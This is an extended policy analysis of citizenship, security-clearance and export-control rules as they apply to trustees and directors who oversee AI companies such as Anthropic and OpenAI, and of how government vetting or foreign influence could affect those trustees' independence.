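Executive Order 12968, issued in 1995, allows only US citizens to become eligible for access to classified information, according to ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens*. *Procedural Points 5 Gaining a Limited Access Authorization (LAA)*, by the law firm Tully Rinckey, notes that permanent residents do not qualify. The usual justification is that a foreign citizen may owe legal duties to another government. The rule applies to citizens of close allies as well as hostile states.

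The main exception is a "limited access authorization", which lets a non-citizen see particular information classified as Confidential or Secret. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the government can grant one only in "rare circumstances", when a specific contract urgently needs someone's unusual skills and no US citizen who holds or could get a clearance is readily available. A senior official at the contracting agency must approve it. In guidance archived in 2012, the Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, also wanted a letter from the agency stating that the contractor could not hire a qualified citizen in time.

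An authorization never covers Top Secret information, intelligence, nuclear weapons data, or anything that officials have not approved for release to the person's own country. It also ends with the project, according to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*.

These limits suit a technical specialist. For example, if a military contract needed a Canadian engineer who knew an unusual way to shrink a model to run on a drone, the engineer could do the work with only that project's documents.

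A trustee would need broader access. Judging whether the military was keeping to a company's rules might require comparing several contracts, some of them Top Secret. The authorization also excludes information about whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon and which foreign spies were trying to steal its weights, the two subjects on which a trustee might most want classified facts. A company would also struggle to show that no US citizen had the good judgement it wanted from a trustee. A board resolution excluding the trustee from classified information is much more realistic.

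An authorization is not a clearance, so it probably would not satisfy the requirement that a cleared company's chief executive and board chair hold clearances. A foreign trustee could keep a seat on the board, but having a foreign chair would be a serious obstacle to the company's clearance.

### Who counts as foreign

A permanent resident counts as foreign under the clearance rules but not under the main export rules. A company could therefore be allowed to show a trustee with a green card its most sensitive technology but not a memo classified Secret.

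US citizens who also hold another nationality can get clearances. Under the federal adjudicative guidelines, a second nationality does not by itself disqualify an applicant, but officials look for signs that the applicant has put another country's interests first or concealed the connection. They also consider every applicant's foreign relatives, property and business interests.

| Trustee's status | Can hold a US clearance? | Foreign on the contractor's disclosure form? | Foreign under the main export rules? |
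|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign national abroad or on a work visa | No; limited access in rare cases | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent resident | No; limited access in rare cases | Yes | No |
| Dual citizen of the US and another country | Yes, if the investigation is favourable | No | No |
| US citizen with foreign ties | Yes, if the investigation is favourable | No, but the company may have to disclose the ties | No |

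The official biographies of most current trustees do not give their citizenship. Paul Nakasone's citizenship is the easiest to establish, because US law requires regular commissioned officers in the armed forces to be citizens. Having been born or having worked abroad would not show that any of the others is a foreign national.

### What companies must disclose on Standard Form 328

A company seeking a facility clearance must complete Standard Form 328, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025). A company representative certifies the answers in front of a witness, and a knowingly false answer is a crime. The wording below comes from the May 2025 edition, but GSA's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026) lists a February 2026 revision as current, so a company should check the current questions before answering.

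Question 3 covers foreign persons who sit on the organisation's "governing body" or "hold a management position". The instructions expressly include trustees. A company that answers "yes" must give each person's citizenship, immigration status, duties, and clearance or exclusion status. It must also describe their earlier professional, academic and family ties to its managers and owners.

An older version, quoted by the industrial security group FISWG (2017), referred to "non-U.S. citizens" instead of "foreign persons". The change probably makes little difference to trustees, because the new term comes from the rules on foreign investment, which also treat permanent residents as foreign.

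Question 4 is closer to what Anthropic's trust does. It covers any foreign person who could control, directly or through others, who joins an organisation's board or how long members stay, even if that person has never used the power. The company must explain whether the person can act alone or needs the consent of others, and whether those others are also foreign.

Question 8 can apply to US citizens. A company must answer "yes" if any of its managers or directors also holds a position with a foreign organisation, and must submit a statement about the job, including how much of the person's time it takes and how often they visit. Vas Narasimhan, whom Anthropic's trust elected to the company's board, runs the Swiss drug company Novartis, so Anthropic would have to answer "yes" whatever his nationality.

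### One foreign trustee or a foreign majority

Suppose one of Anthropic's five trustees were Australian. The company could argue that question 3 does not apply because the trust is not its governing body, but the form's definition of management positions includes trustees and any other position that a company's governance documents identify. Answering "yes" would be safer, especially since there is a penalty for misleading answers.

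Anthropic could probably answer "no" to question 4. If the trust elects directors by majority vote, as it elects new trustees, one trustee cannot control an election. But the government's test of foreign influence is broader than this question and can cover the ability to influence the choice of even one director. The agency would probably want to know about the Australian trustee but would be unlikely to refuse a clearance over one vote in five.

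Two foreign trustees would still be a minority of the five. But if one seat were vacant, as one was in October, they would be half of the remaining four and could block any appointment.

Three trustees who were not US citizens could elect most of Anthropic's directors and choose their own successors, so Anthropic would almost certainly have to answer "yes" to question 4 on the form. The trust itself might also become a "foreign person", since the form's definition includes any entity that a foreign person controls or could control.

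Anthropic could reply that three people from three countries do not amount to one foreign interest. This would be somewhat persuasive if the trustees were, say, Kenyan, Danish and South Korean, with no agreement to vote together. But the form covers power even if it is never used, and an agency might not want to rely on the trustees continuing to disagree.

A foreign majority on the OpenAI Foundation's board would be an even clearer case, because the foundation appoints all the company's directors. On the form, an organisation includes its parents, so if the foundation met the definition of a parent, OpenAI would also have to disclose individual foreign directors of the foundation.

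### How the agency assesses foreign influence

A "yes" on the form starts an assessment of foreign ownership, control or influence. Under the contractor rules, the agency considers how much power the foreign interest has, whether a foreign government is behind it, the foreign country's record of spying on the United States, and the sensitivity of the information the company would receive. An Australian trustee would therefore probably cause less concern than a Chinese one with the same voting power.

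If the agency finds too much foreign influence, the company cannot get a facility clearance until it accepts measures to reduce the risk. If the influence is weak, a formal board resolution may be enough. If it is stronger, the government can require the company to add government-approved directors or to transfer the foreign owner's voting rights to cleared US citizens.

The government designed these measures for foreign shareholders, who can give up their votes and still keep their profits, but Anthropic's trustees receive no profits. If approved US citizens cast the trust's votes, the trustees would lose their main power, and Anthropic would give up much of its own system of oversight to keep its classified work. Replacing enough foreign trustees to restore a US majority would do less damage.

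### Export controls on what a trustee sees

Export controls can affect a foreign trustee even if the company does no classified work. The Export Administration Regulations cover technology with both civilian and military uses. Under the rule quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, releasing controlled "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If the company would need a licence to send the technology to that country, it would also need one to show it to the trustee in the United States.

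The rule exempts US citizens, permanent residents, and certain refugees and people with asylum. An Australian trustee on a work visa would be a foreign person until they became a permanent resident.

Most of what trustees read is probably outside these controls, because a budget, a summary of safety tests or a list of board candidates does not teach anyone how to build a model, though a technical report with source code might. Separate rules cover military technology. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, giving foreign persons controlled technical data can count as a "defense service" even inside the United States. A lawyer would therefore need to review any briefing on a model adapted for weapons before a foreign trustee received it.

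Using a model is harder to classify. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department had long held that letting foreigners use software on a US server was not an export, provided they received no code or controlled technology. The department's June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 departed from that position. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the order's claim of authority "novel". One of the rules the order cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from every country.

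The department's best defence may rest on "distillation", which means training a new model on another model's answers. If a competitor can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, access to the model resembles a transfer of technology. The Harvard Law Review essay argues in response that the regulations do not count giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in court, but the department withdrew the restrictions a week later. The status of the case is unclear.

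The order would have affected a foreign trustee for longer than a foreign engineer. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June the department let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again and also exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees. An outside trustee is not an employee, so a foreign trustee would have had to wait until the restrictions ended on 30 June, unless the list of partners included the trust.

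### The current US position on model weights

No export classification now exists specifically for AI model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, created one, known as 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced models. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the change removed 4E091. The new restrictions concern advanced chips and the data centres that rent out their computing power.

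Companies still cannot assume that they may share model weights with any foreign trustee. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, access to weights is probably a release of technology, unlike ordinary use of a model. Weights could also fall under an existing control if they were needed to develop another controlled item. And the Commerce Department could send a company another letter like the one in June, effective immediately.

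This should rarely matter in practice, because a trustee has little reason to handle model weights. Trustees need to know whether the company protects the weights well, and the company can answer that question without giving anyone a copy.

### Helen Toner on OpenAI's board

OpenAI's 2023 board included Helen Toner, a researcher and Australian national. No public evidence suggests that the contractor rules applied to the board at the time.

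If OpenAI had sought a facility clearance that year, it would have had to disclose Toner under question 3. She could not have controlled an election with one vote in six, so the answer to question 4 would probably have been "no". But a foreign director can decide an important question without controlling the board. Four of the six directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman, and if Toner had sided with Altman and Greg Brockman, the board would have split three to three and the dismissal would presumably have failed.

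Her nationality would have made little difference to the information the directors say they lacked, none of which is known to have been classified.

Toner's citizenship could have mattered more for judging the threat of foreign spying. A limited access authorization would not have let her receive a classified briefing on that threat, because it excludes intelligence even for citizens of close allies. Another director would have had to attend and could not have told her what was said.

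In 2023, Toner would have been exempt from export rules if she was a permanent resident, but a foreign person under them if she was on a temporary visa. Her immigration status at the time is unclear.

### Britain's approach

Britain relies less on a single citizenship test. Foreign nationals can get some British security clearances, usually after living in the country long enough for officials to check their background, but the government reserves certain posts for British nationals.

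The British government uses nationality rules to protect control of important defence companies. It holds a special share in BAE Systems, the country's largest defence contractor, and the company cannot change some of its articles of association without the government's consent. Foreigners can be directors, but those articles reserve the post of chief executive for a British citizen and give British directors a majority say in the board's decisions.

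A similar rule for Anthropic would require US citizens to hold at least three of the trust's five seats. It would prevent a foreign majority while still allowing some foreign trustees. The comparison with BAE is imperfect because BAE is mainly a defence company and Anthropic is not. Anthropic could adopt such a rule itself, without giving the government a share or a veto.

### Should trustees have to be US citizens?

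OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their missions as benefiting humanity, and most of humanity is not American. An entirely American group of trustees might overlook harms that fall mainly on other countries. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, for example, one of the uses the company refused to allow was mass *domestic* surveillance, a refusal that protects people in the United States. A trustee from Kenya or Germany might be quicker to ask what the company would allow the military to do to people in other countries.

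Foreign trustees would also widen the choice of candidates and might help a company persuade other governments that its oversight is not simply an extension of US policy. One or two foreign trustees would not guarantee any of this, since they could be as close to the US government as their American colleagues.

The security case for a citizenship rule is strongest for countries that can force their citizens to help their intelligence services. A trustee with family in such a country could face threats that no interview would reveal in advance. Even a loyal trustee could become a target because of what they know. But citizenship is a poor substitute for looking at a person's actual ties, because a US citizen with relatives there could face the same pressure. The government has also given clearances to citizens who turned out to be spies, including Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen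 of the FBI.

A strict rule would also do little to increase Anthropic's access to classified information. The government would probably exclude the company's trustees from that information whether or not they were American, so a foreign trustee would usually know as much about classified work as the others. Limiting the number of foreign trustees and carrying out individual checks would deal with most of the risk to the company's eligibility.

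The case for requiring citizenship is stronger for the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can halt a model's release, and it may need classified evidence to do so wisely. If OpenAI wanted every member to see that evidence, every member would have to be a US citizen. It could instead include a foreign expert and leave the classified reviews to a smaller group of cleared members, but the expert would then have to vote on some releases without knowing all the reasons for concern.

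## How government vetting could weaken a trustee's independence

Government vetting could give US officials influence over trustees who may sometimes have to oppose what the government wants. This influence would be greatest if trustees needed a clearance to keep their seats. An agency could then block or remove someone the trust or foundation had chosen, and courts would rarely examine the agency's reasons. If a clearance only determined what trustees could read, those who lost it would have less information but could still vote.

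Leaving trustees unvetted has its own danger. A foreign government could bribe, threaten or deceive them, which would destroy their independence just as surely.

### A veto over who can serve

If OpenAI or Anthropic required every trustee to hold a clearance, the government could reject any candidate by denying the clearance. It could not nominate anyone, but repeated denials could shape a group as small as Anthropic's trust. If officials rejected candidates who wanted strict limits on military use and cleared three who did not, those three would form a majority of the five trustees and could choose all later trustees.

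Delay could have a similar effect. An eight-month investigation would take up most of a new Anthropic trustee's one-year term. The trust could leave the seat empty or pick someone who already held a clearance, and who had therefore probably worked for the government or one of its contractors. Temporary eligibility would shorten the wait, but the agency also decides whether to grant it.

The veto could also affect who becomes a trustee even if officials never used it. Trustees who expected officials to reject a well-known critic of the Pentagon might never propose one, and outsiders would not find out.

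The adjudicative guidelines limit this veto power because they do not treat disagreement with government policy as a reason to refuse a clearance. Renewing a trustee's term would not require a new clearance, so officials would not get a new veto every year. They also would have no veto over trustees whom the company had excluded from classified information, unless the company itself required clearances.

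### Suspension and revocation

An agency can suspend a person's clearance while it investigates a concern, and revoke the clearance if it decides against them. A trustee who lost clearance either way would probably have to leave if the role required it, and would otherwise stay in place with less information.

The threat of losing a clearance would matter most to people who need one for other work. A trustee who also advises the military could lose that role too, while a retired economist might lose very little. The people best qualified to judge military uses of AI may therefore be the easiest for the government to pressure.

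Since January 2025, the Trump administration has taken clearances from many prominent people, in what PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* called a "favored retributive tactic". In March 2025, the White House revoked the access of nearly 20 people, including Joe Biden and Kamala Harris, saying it was "no longer in the national interest". In April, it acted against Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency, and Miles Taylor, a former homeland security official. The White House's *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship* linked Krebs to censorship, and its *Addressing Risks Associated with an Egregious Leaker and Disseminator of Falsehoods* (2025) accused Taylor of publishing classified conversations in a book. That August, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, named 37 more people, accusing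 them of offences such as politicising intelligence. One of them writes in *Purged by Tweet* (The Steady State and Hannah, 2026) that he learned of it from a friend and never received a specific allegation. In August 2026, the Pentagon revoked the clearance of Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, for allegedly telling a media outlet classified details about Air Force One. According to Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026), Kendall denies this and suggests that his criticism of the administration may be the real reason.

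Kendall's position is the closest to a trustee's. He had left government, sat on the board of a military association, and had told newspapers he was concerned about how quickly the government had modified a donated jet for the president. A trustee who told a journalist that the military had deployed a model too quickly could face a similar accusation. The trustee would find it hard to answer if the Pentagon did not specify which information was classified, as Kendall's lawyer says happened in his case.

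A dispute between the White House and one trustee could also affect other people's clearances. The order against Taylor suspended clearances at organisations associated with him, including the University of Pennsylvania, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Addresses Risks Associated with Miles Taylor* (2025). The order against Krebs did the same at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company. SentinelOne said in CRN's *Trump Revokes Security Clearance For Former CISA Director Chris Krebs* that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and it expected no material effect on its business. An AI company with hundreds of cleared engineers could suffer much more, so its managers would have a reason to prefer trustees who avoided public arguments with the White House.

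These cases involve a tiny share of clearance holders, who number more than four million according to *Security-Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights* (Goldberg 2022). Most holders can expect the ordinary process, but trustees of a leading AI company are more prominent than most of them and more likely to clash publicly with the government.

### Limits on appeal

Someone who holds a clearance through a defence contractor can normally defend it if the government tries to revoke it. The government sends a "Statement of Reasons", and the person can respond with evidence, request a hearing before an administrative judge, and appeal to a board within the Pentagon. These protections followed *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), in which the Supreme Court sided with an engineer who had lost his clearance without a chance to confront the witnesses against him. A trustee cleared as one of a company's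 key managers would probably have the same rights.

An agency can avoid this process by deciding that a trustee no longer needs access. That decision does not lead to the same hearing because it is not a finding that the trustee is untrustworthy.

Courts offer much less protection. Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine repair base, lost his job when the Navy refused him a clearance, citing his undisclosed criminal convictions and problems with alcohol. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, could not review the Navy's judgement of him. The court reasoned that a clearance decision predicts how someone will behave, and that outsiders lack the expertise to second-guess that prediction. The board could check only whether the Navy had refused the clearance, whether the job required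 one, and whether the Navy had followed the necessary procedures.

*Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (Fisher, 2009) points out that the Egan case was originally about what Congress meant in a statute. Lower courts have since applied its reasoning much more broadly. For example, Mahmoud Hegab, a budget analyst at an intelligence agency, alleged that he lost his clearance because of his wife's religion and her work for an Islamic organisation. According to FAS's *Court Says Review of Security Clearance Dispute is "Prohibited"*, a federal judge in Virginia dismissed his case, reasoning that he could not review the decision even if prejudice had caused it.

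Courts have left some room for challenges. Four months after *Egan*, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Supreme Court let a CIA employee who was dismissed after disclosing that he was gay bring constitutional claims, though he eventually lost. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears many clearance disputes, has since distinguished between officials' judgement of a person and the methods they use to reach it. In 1993 it let employees challenge questions on a security form, and in 2012 it allowed a claim that a government employee had knowingly supplied false information to trigger a review.

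The same court took a much stricter view in *Lee v. Garland* (2024). According to Hall Approved's *An opinion was released in case 20-5221, Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland*, the FBI had revoked Jason Lee's clearance after a series of polygraph tests, one of which ended when he refused to say what he had told the media. The court held that it could not hear even constitutional challenges to the FBI's judgement of him. It left open the possibility that Congress could limit officials' discretion by law.

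The main current test involves Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represented the whistleblower whose complaint led to President Trump's first impeachment. The White House revoked his security clearance, along with other people's, in March 2025. In *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that officials had never assessed him individually and had denied him the usual process because of his clients. The court issued a preliminary injunction, and Zaid regained his access in January 2026.

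The government appealed, arguing that the Constitution leaves clearance decisions to the executive branch, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored* (2026). Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al* reports that government lawyers argued in May that courts could not review a revocation made for any reason, even one made over an unpaid bribe. The Knight Institute's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) shows that the appeal was still undecided in June. It is unclear whether the court has ruled since.

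If Zaid's victory stands, it would help trustees challenge a blanket order, but not an individual decision with a plausible excuse. If the president removed every Anthropic trustee's clearance in one memorandum, the trustees could argue that nobody had assessed them individually. But if an agency reviewed one trustee's file and decided that her foreign friendships made her a risk, a court would probably refuse to consider whether her criticism of the Pentagon was the real reason.

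Trustees in California might have a slightly better chance of challenging a clearance decision in court. Goldberg notes that the federal appeals court for the western states allows judges to hear plausible constitutional challenges to these decisions, although it refuses to review the merits of the decisions themselves. In April 2026, the federal appeals court in Chicago ruled that *Egan* does not remove a court's jurisdiction, but it still rejected a former homeland security employee's retaliation claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026).

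### Reporting foreign contacts and finances

People with clearances must keep the government informed about their private lives. Under a 2017 directive, Security Executive Agent Directive 3, they must report personal foreign travel, contact with suspected foreign spies, and continuing relationships with foreigners that involve affection or personal obligation. People with Top Secret clearances must also report things like foreign bank accounts and unexpected gains of $10,000 or more.

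A cleared trustee would probably have to report a friendship with a Chinese safety researcher or a German regulator, though usually not a single conversation at a conference. The trustee might avoid such friendships to save trouble, and so hear fewer views from outside the United States.

These duties could also make a trustee more dependent on the company. People cleared through a contractor usually report to its security officer, who works for the managers whom the trustee is meant to help oversee. The company must also report adverse information to the agency. A manager who wanted to weaken a trustee could use that duty to send a damaging account, and the trustee might lose access during the investigation. The contractor rules forbid reports based on rumour or innuendo, but a true and embarrassing fact would be enough to start an inquiry.

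The duties do not cover a trustee's votes or conversations with other trustees. Officials would learn more about the trustee's friends and finances than about the trustee's plans for the company.

### Lifelong secrecy and review before publication

Every clearance holder signs a non-disclosure agreement that binds them for life unless the government releases them in writing. It covers only classified information, so a former trustee could still criticise the company or the president. If they disclosed classified information, the government could prosecute them and claim any money they made from doing so.

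Some clearance holders must also submit their writing to officials before publication. The standard agreement does not require this for everything they write, but the agreement for sensitive compartmented information requires review of any text that might contain or describe such information. Contractor rules separately bar a company from publishing even unclassified information about a classified contract without government approval.

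Failing to submit a text for review can be costly even if the text contains no secrets. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had not submitted for review. The government had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book revealed nothing classified.

A cleared trustee who wanted to use Anthropic's public benefit report to criticise a classified deployment might first have to show the passage to the department using the model. Reviewers are supposed to remove only classified information, but a long review could make the criticism useless. An uncleared trustee who relied on newspaper reports could probably make the same point immediately.

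Secrecy could also make a good decision look arbitrary. If trustees replaced two directors because of a classified incident, they could not publicly explain why, and employees might react as OpenAI's staff did to the board's vague explanation in 2023. Trustees could still take their concerns to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but federal protections against retaliation mainly cover employees and might not extend to an outside trustee.

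### A narrower pool of candidates

A clearance requirement would rule out foreign nationals and discourage some Americans. AI research is unusually international, and a researcher with parents in China might expect a long investigation even if officials eventually approved her. A civil liberties lawyer might refuse on principle to give the government so much personal information. A retired general would probably be less discouraged because the process would be familiar.

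Over time, a vetting requirement could favour people who have spent their careers in or near government. Such people can be excellent trustees, and some would be more willing than a newcomer to tell a general he was wrong. But a group made up only of former officials might share assumptions about which military uses of AI are normal.

Anthropic's trust needs only five people, and millions of Americans hold clearances, so there would be enough eligible candidates. It would be harder to find ones who also understood AI, had no financial interest in the company and were willing to oppose both its managers and the government.

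### Who would vet Anthropic's trustees

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which would normally handle Anthropic's clearances, is part of the department that designated the company a supply-chain risk. If Anthropic sought a facility clearance during the dispute, one part of the department would be vetting the company's overseers while another fought the company in court.

This would not necessarily make the vetting unfair. Career officials would apply the same guidelines as in any other case, and a trustee's support for limits on military use would not be a valid ground for refusal. But a long personal history usually contains something officials could treat as a concern, and a trustee would struggle to prove that the dispute had led officials to judge it more harshly.

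The Pentagon's interests could also make it too lenient. It uses OpenAI's models, so it has a reason to want trustees who will keep them available. A candidate the Pentagon cleared quickly could be less independent of it than one it refused.

### Unpaid trustees

Any unpaid trustees would have less reason to accept the burdens of a clearance. The application covers ten years of homes and jobs, and generally seven years of foreign travel and close foreign contacts. Someone who runs an international charity could spend days reconstructing this history, and more time later on interviews and reports.

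The information a trustee discloses during vetting could be stolen. In 2015, the US government revealed that hackers had taken background investigation records on 21.5 million people, including applicants' relatives and partners. US officials suspected China. If a trustee had told investigators about a debt or an affair, a foreign spy service that stole the record could use it to blackmail them.

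The trustee would also take on legal risks. Knowingly giving a false answer on the form can lead to up to five years in prison, and mishandling national defence information can lead to up to ten. The trustee would face these penalties personally, even if the company agreed to pay for a lawyer.

Pay could make a trustee more or less independent, depending on who controlled it. If managers could raise, cut or end the fee each year, a trustee who relied on it would have a reason to please them. But an unpaid trustee needs another source of income, and whoever provides it may have their own interests. A professor whose laboratory depends on military grants might be more careful about offending the Pentagon than one with a secure fee from the trust. Unpaid service also favours people who are rich or retired.

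A fixed fee that managers could not change would probably do the least harm. It should be large enough to pay a trustee for the work but small enough that they could afford to resign. It would do little to prevent bribery, because a foreign government could easily offer more.

A person can be eligible for a clearance without being paid. Officials consider an applicant's finances, including debts and unexplained wealth, but do not require a salary. The University of California's regents are unpaid, and its board chair applied for a clearance in 2024. Pay matters more for how a trustee could apply, because an unpaid trustee could not qualify as a consultant.

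### How a foreign state could influence an unvetted trustee

One reason to vet trustees and directors is that a foreign intelligence service could gain a lot by controlling them. Five trustees choose most of Anthropic's board, so a service that controlled three of them could gradually replace the directors responsible for protecting the company's models. Even one trustee under its control could reveal planned transactions, describe disagreements among the company's leaders, or recommend a friendly candidate for a vacant seat. A compromised member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could also reveal unreleased test results.

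A foreign government could bribe a trustee indirectly by funding their research institute, hiring their spouse or buying a failing business from them for more than it is worth. A trustee with large hidden debts would be especially vulnerable, and colleagues might notice nothing wrong until long after the trustee had begun to return the favours.

Coercion can work on people who would never take a bribe. Security officers in an authoritarian country could threaten a trustee's brother who lives there, or threaten to publish evidence of an affair. The trustee might keep voting normally for years, then give way on the one decision the foreign government cared about.

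A trustee might be deceived into helping a foreign state without knowing it. In 2020, Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean, pleaded guilty in the United States to acting illegally as an agent of Chinese intelligence. He had used a fake consulting company to collect CVs, and had paid Americans for reports that they believed were for clients in Asia. Someone posing as a client could similarly ask an AI trustee for a confidential paper on how the company makes safety decisions.

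Foreign influence is also harder to expose than pressure from Washington. Zaid could sue over the revocation of his clearance, and Kendall could complain on television. A trustee who had secretly taken Chinese or Russian money would want to hide it, and the other trustees could not resist pressure they did not know about. American voters can also eventually remove an administration, and courts can rule against it, but they have no such control over a foreign intelligence service.

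These are good reasons to vet trustees, but weaker reasons to require them to hold a government clearance. Most of the CVs that Yeo's fake company received came from US military and government personnel with clearances, so a clearance can make someone a more attractive target. The US government is also the more immediate source of pressure on an American company, since it can be a customer, a regulator and an opponent in court at the same time.

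### Which threat each kind of vetting reduces

A government background investigation is most useful against weaknesses that already exist. Investigators can find debts and undisclosed foreign income, and a trustee who has already told them about an embarrassing secret is harder to blackmail with it. Later checks and reports can reveal new problems, and through them the trustee has someone to tell if a stranger makes a suspicious offer.

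| Kind of vetting | What it reduces most | What it could miss | Influence it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government background investigation | Bribery of people in debt; blackmail over past conduct | Deception; threats that begin later | Officials can block candidates if the seat requires a clearance |
| Continuing checks and reports | New debts; later threats and approaches by spies | Approaches that the trustee hides or does not recognise | Officials learn about private contacts and can withdraw access |
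| Check by the company or a private investigator | Conflicts of interest; undisclosed jobs and funding | Links known only to intelligence agencies | Managers gain influence if they control the check |
| Citizenship requirement | Another state's legal power over its own citizens | Bribery; threats to relatives abroad | None over sitting trustees, but foreign candidates lose their chance |

These checks do little against skilled deception, because an honest trustee with no debts can still believe a false story. A briefing on how foreign spies approach people would help more, and much of it could be unclassified.

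For trustees who will never see classified information, a private background check could find many of the debts and conflicts that government vetting would find, without giving the government power over their seats. Its main weakness is that investigators cannot search intelligence records. If a foreign spy service had already targeted a candidate, an American agency might be the only organization able to warn the trust, and it could do so without having a veto over the appointment.

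## Ways to vet trustees and keep them independent

An AI company could vet its trustees without giving the government or company managers control over them, but it would probably need more than one kind of check. Private checks run by the trustees themselves would suit access to company secrets. For classified work, two or three trustees could hold clearances and report unclassified conclusions to the others, provided that they kept their seats if they lost their clearances.

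The nearest precedent comes from foreign-owned defence contractors, some of whose directors need the US government's approval. Their experience suggests that directors can resist pressure more easily when their seats are secure and their pay is fixed, but that these protections do not guarantee they will.

### Government-approved directors at foreign-owned contractors

When a foreign investor has a right to seats on a contractor's board, the government can require the contractor to add "outside directors", who are US citizens with security clearances and no other ties to the company. An investor who controls the company may keep some seats, but under the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5220.32, Volume 2* (2014), the outside directors must outnumber the investor's representatives.

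A stricter arrangement takes away the investor's votes. According to DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, three cleared citizens called proxy holders join the board and vote the investor's shares independently. The investor keeps a say in only a few decisions, such as a merger or a bankruptcy. A "voting trust" works almost the same way, except that the investor also gives the three citizens legal title to the shares, and they become trustees.

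These voting trustees are the closest equivalent in the US contractor rules to Anthropic's trustees. Both groups control votes without a right to the profits that normally come with them. But voting trustees must hold security clearances and sit on the company's board, while the role of Anthropic's trustees requires neither.

*The Corporate Governance of National Security* (Verstein, 2018) is the best study of these arrangements and draws on government records and interviews with insiders. Verstein counted 393 companies with such agreements in 2015, of which 76 had proxy holders. Voting trusts had almost disappeared by then.

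### How they get, keep and lose their seats

The company or its foreign investor proposes candidates, and DCSA accepts or rejects them. The agency keeps no list of suitable people, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding FOCI* (foreign ownership, control or influence), a 2009 guide from its predecessor, the Defense Security Service. A 2022 Federal Register notice estimated that 250 nominees a year fill in the agency's questionnaire, which takes about 45 minutes. Nominees must also hold a clearance at the company's level.

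Candidates must be "disinterested", which the 2009 guide defined as having no earlier job, contract or financial relationship with the company, its investor or their affiliates. The test also covered the candidate's immediate family. The OpenAI Foundation says Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, so he would fail the test there. The Defense Security Service's *Partnering With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards* (2018) allowed exceptions for people whose connection was old or slight, but the current rule mentions none. AI companies would probably want such an exception, since few people who have never worked at a leading developer understand its models well.

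The company pays these directors. Most received a five-figure sum each year, a consultant told Verstein, though some seats paid about $200,000. Proxy holders negotiate their pay with the investor at the start, and it cannot change while they serve, so the investor cannot later use pay to reward or punish them. An AI company could easily copy this rule.

Removing an outside director normally requires the agency's consent and an approved successor. One former senior official told Verstein that he knew of no removals in five years. One reason for owners to hesitate is that an unhappy director can complain to the government that the owner is seeking improper control (Brower and Capito, *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era*, 2025).

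Proxy holders are even harder to remove. The investor can dismiss them only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The remaining proxy holders choose the replacement, and the investor can reject their choice at most three times. Like Anthropic's trustees, proxy holders soon end up choosing their own successors.

The government can also withdraw its approval of a director. In its 2018 paper, the Defense Security Service promised to notify the director, the company and the investor first and give them a chance to respond. The promise covers decisions about the director's seat, but not decisions to revoke the director's clearance.

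### The government security committee

Companies with these agreements must set up a permanent board committee to protect classified information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, its members are the outside directors, proxy holders or voting trustees, plus any company officers who hold clearances and sit on the board. An investor's representatives cannot join.

The committee makes sure the company investigates and reports security violations. Its chair sends the government an annual report, which must explain any changes among the company's senior managers and important directors. DCSA meets with the committee at least once a year. According to DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*, the members must also ensure that the agency learns of any known attempt to break the agreement.

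Managers cannot appoint or replace the security officer unless the committee's chair agrees. This power would be especially useful at an AI company. If the trustees had a similar veto over replacing the head of security or safety, that person could bring them bad news with less fear of dismissal. OpenAI's directors had no source with this protection in 2023.

### Whom these directors serve

The government has described outside directors' duties inconsistently. The 2009 guide gives them "the same fiduciary responsibilities" as other directors, but an agreement template that Verstein obtained in 2015 lets them carry out those responsibilities only in ways they think serve the national interest. Brower and Capito likewise put national security first and the interests of the company and its shareholders second. The 2018 government paper acknowledged that boards of this kind must serve "multiple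 masters".

An AI company with a mission to benefit humanity should be wary of copying this ranking. Suppose a model on a military network was helping US forces but causing avoidable deaths among foreign civilians. A director whose first duty was to US national security might keep it running, while one whose first duty was to the mission might try to stop it.

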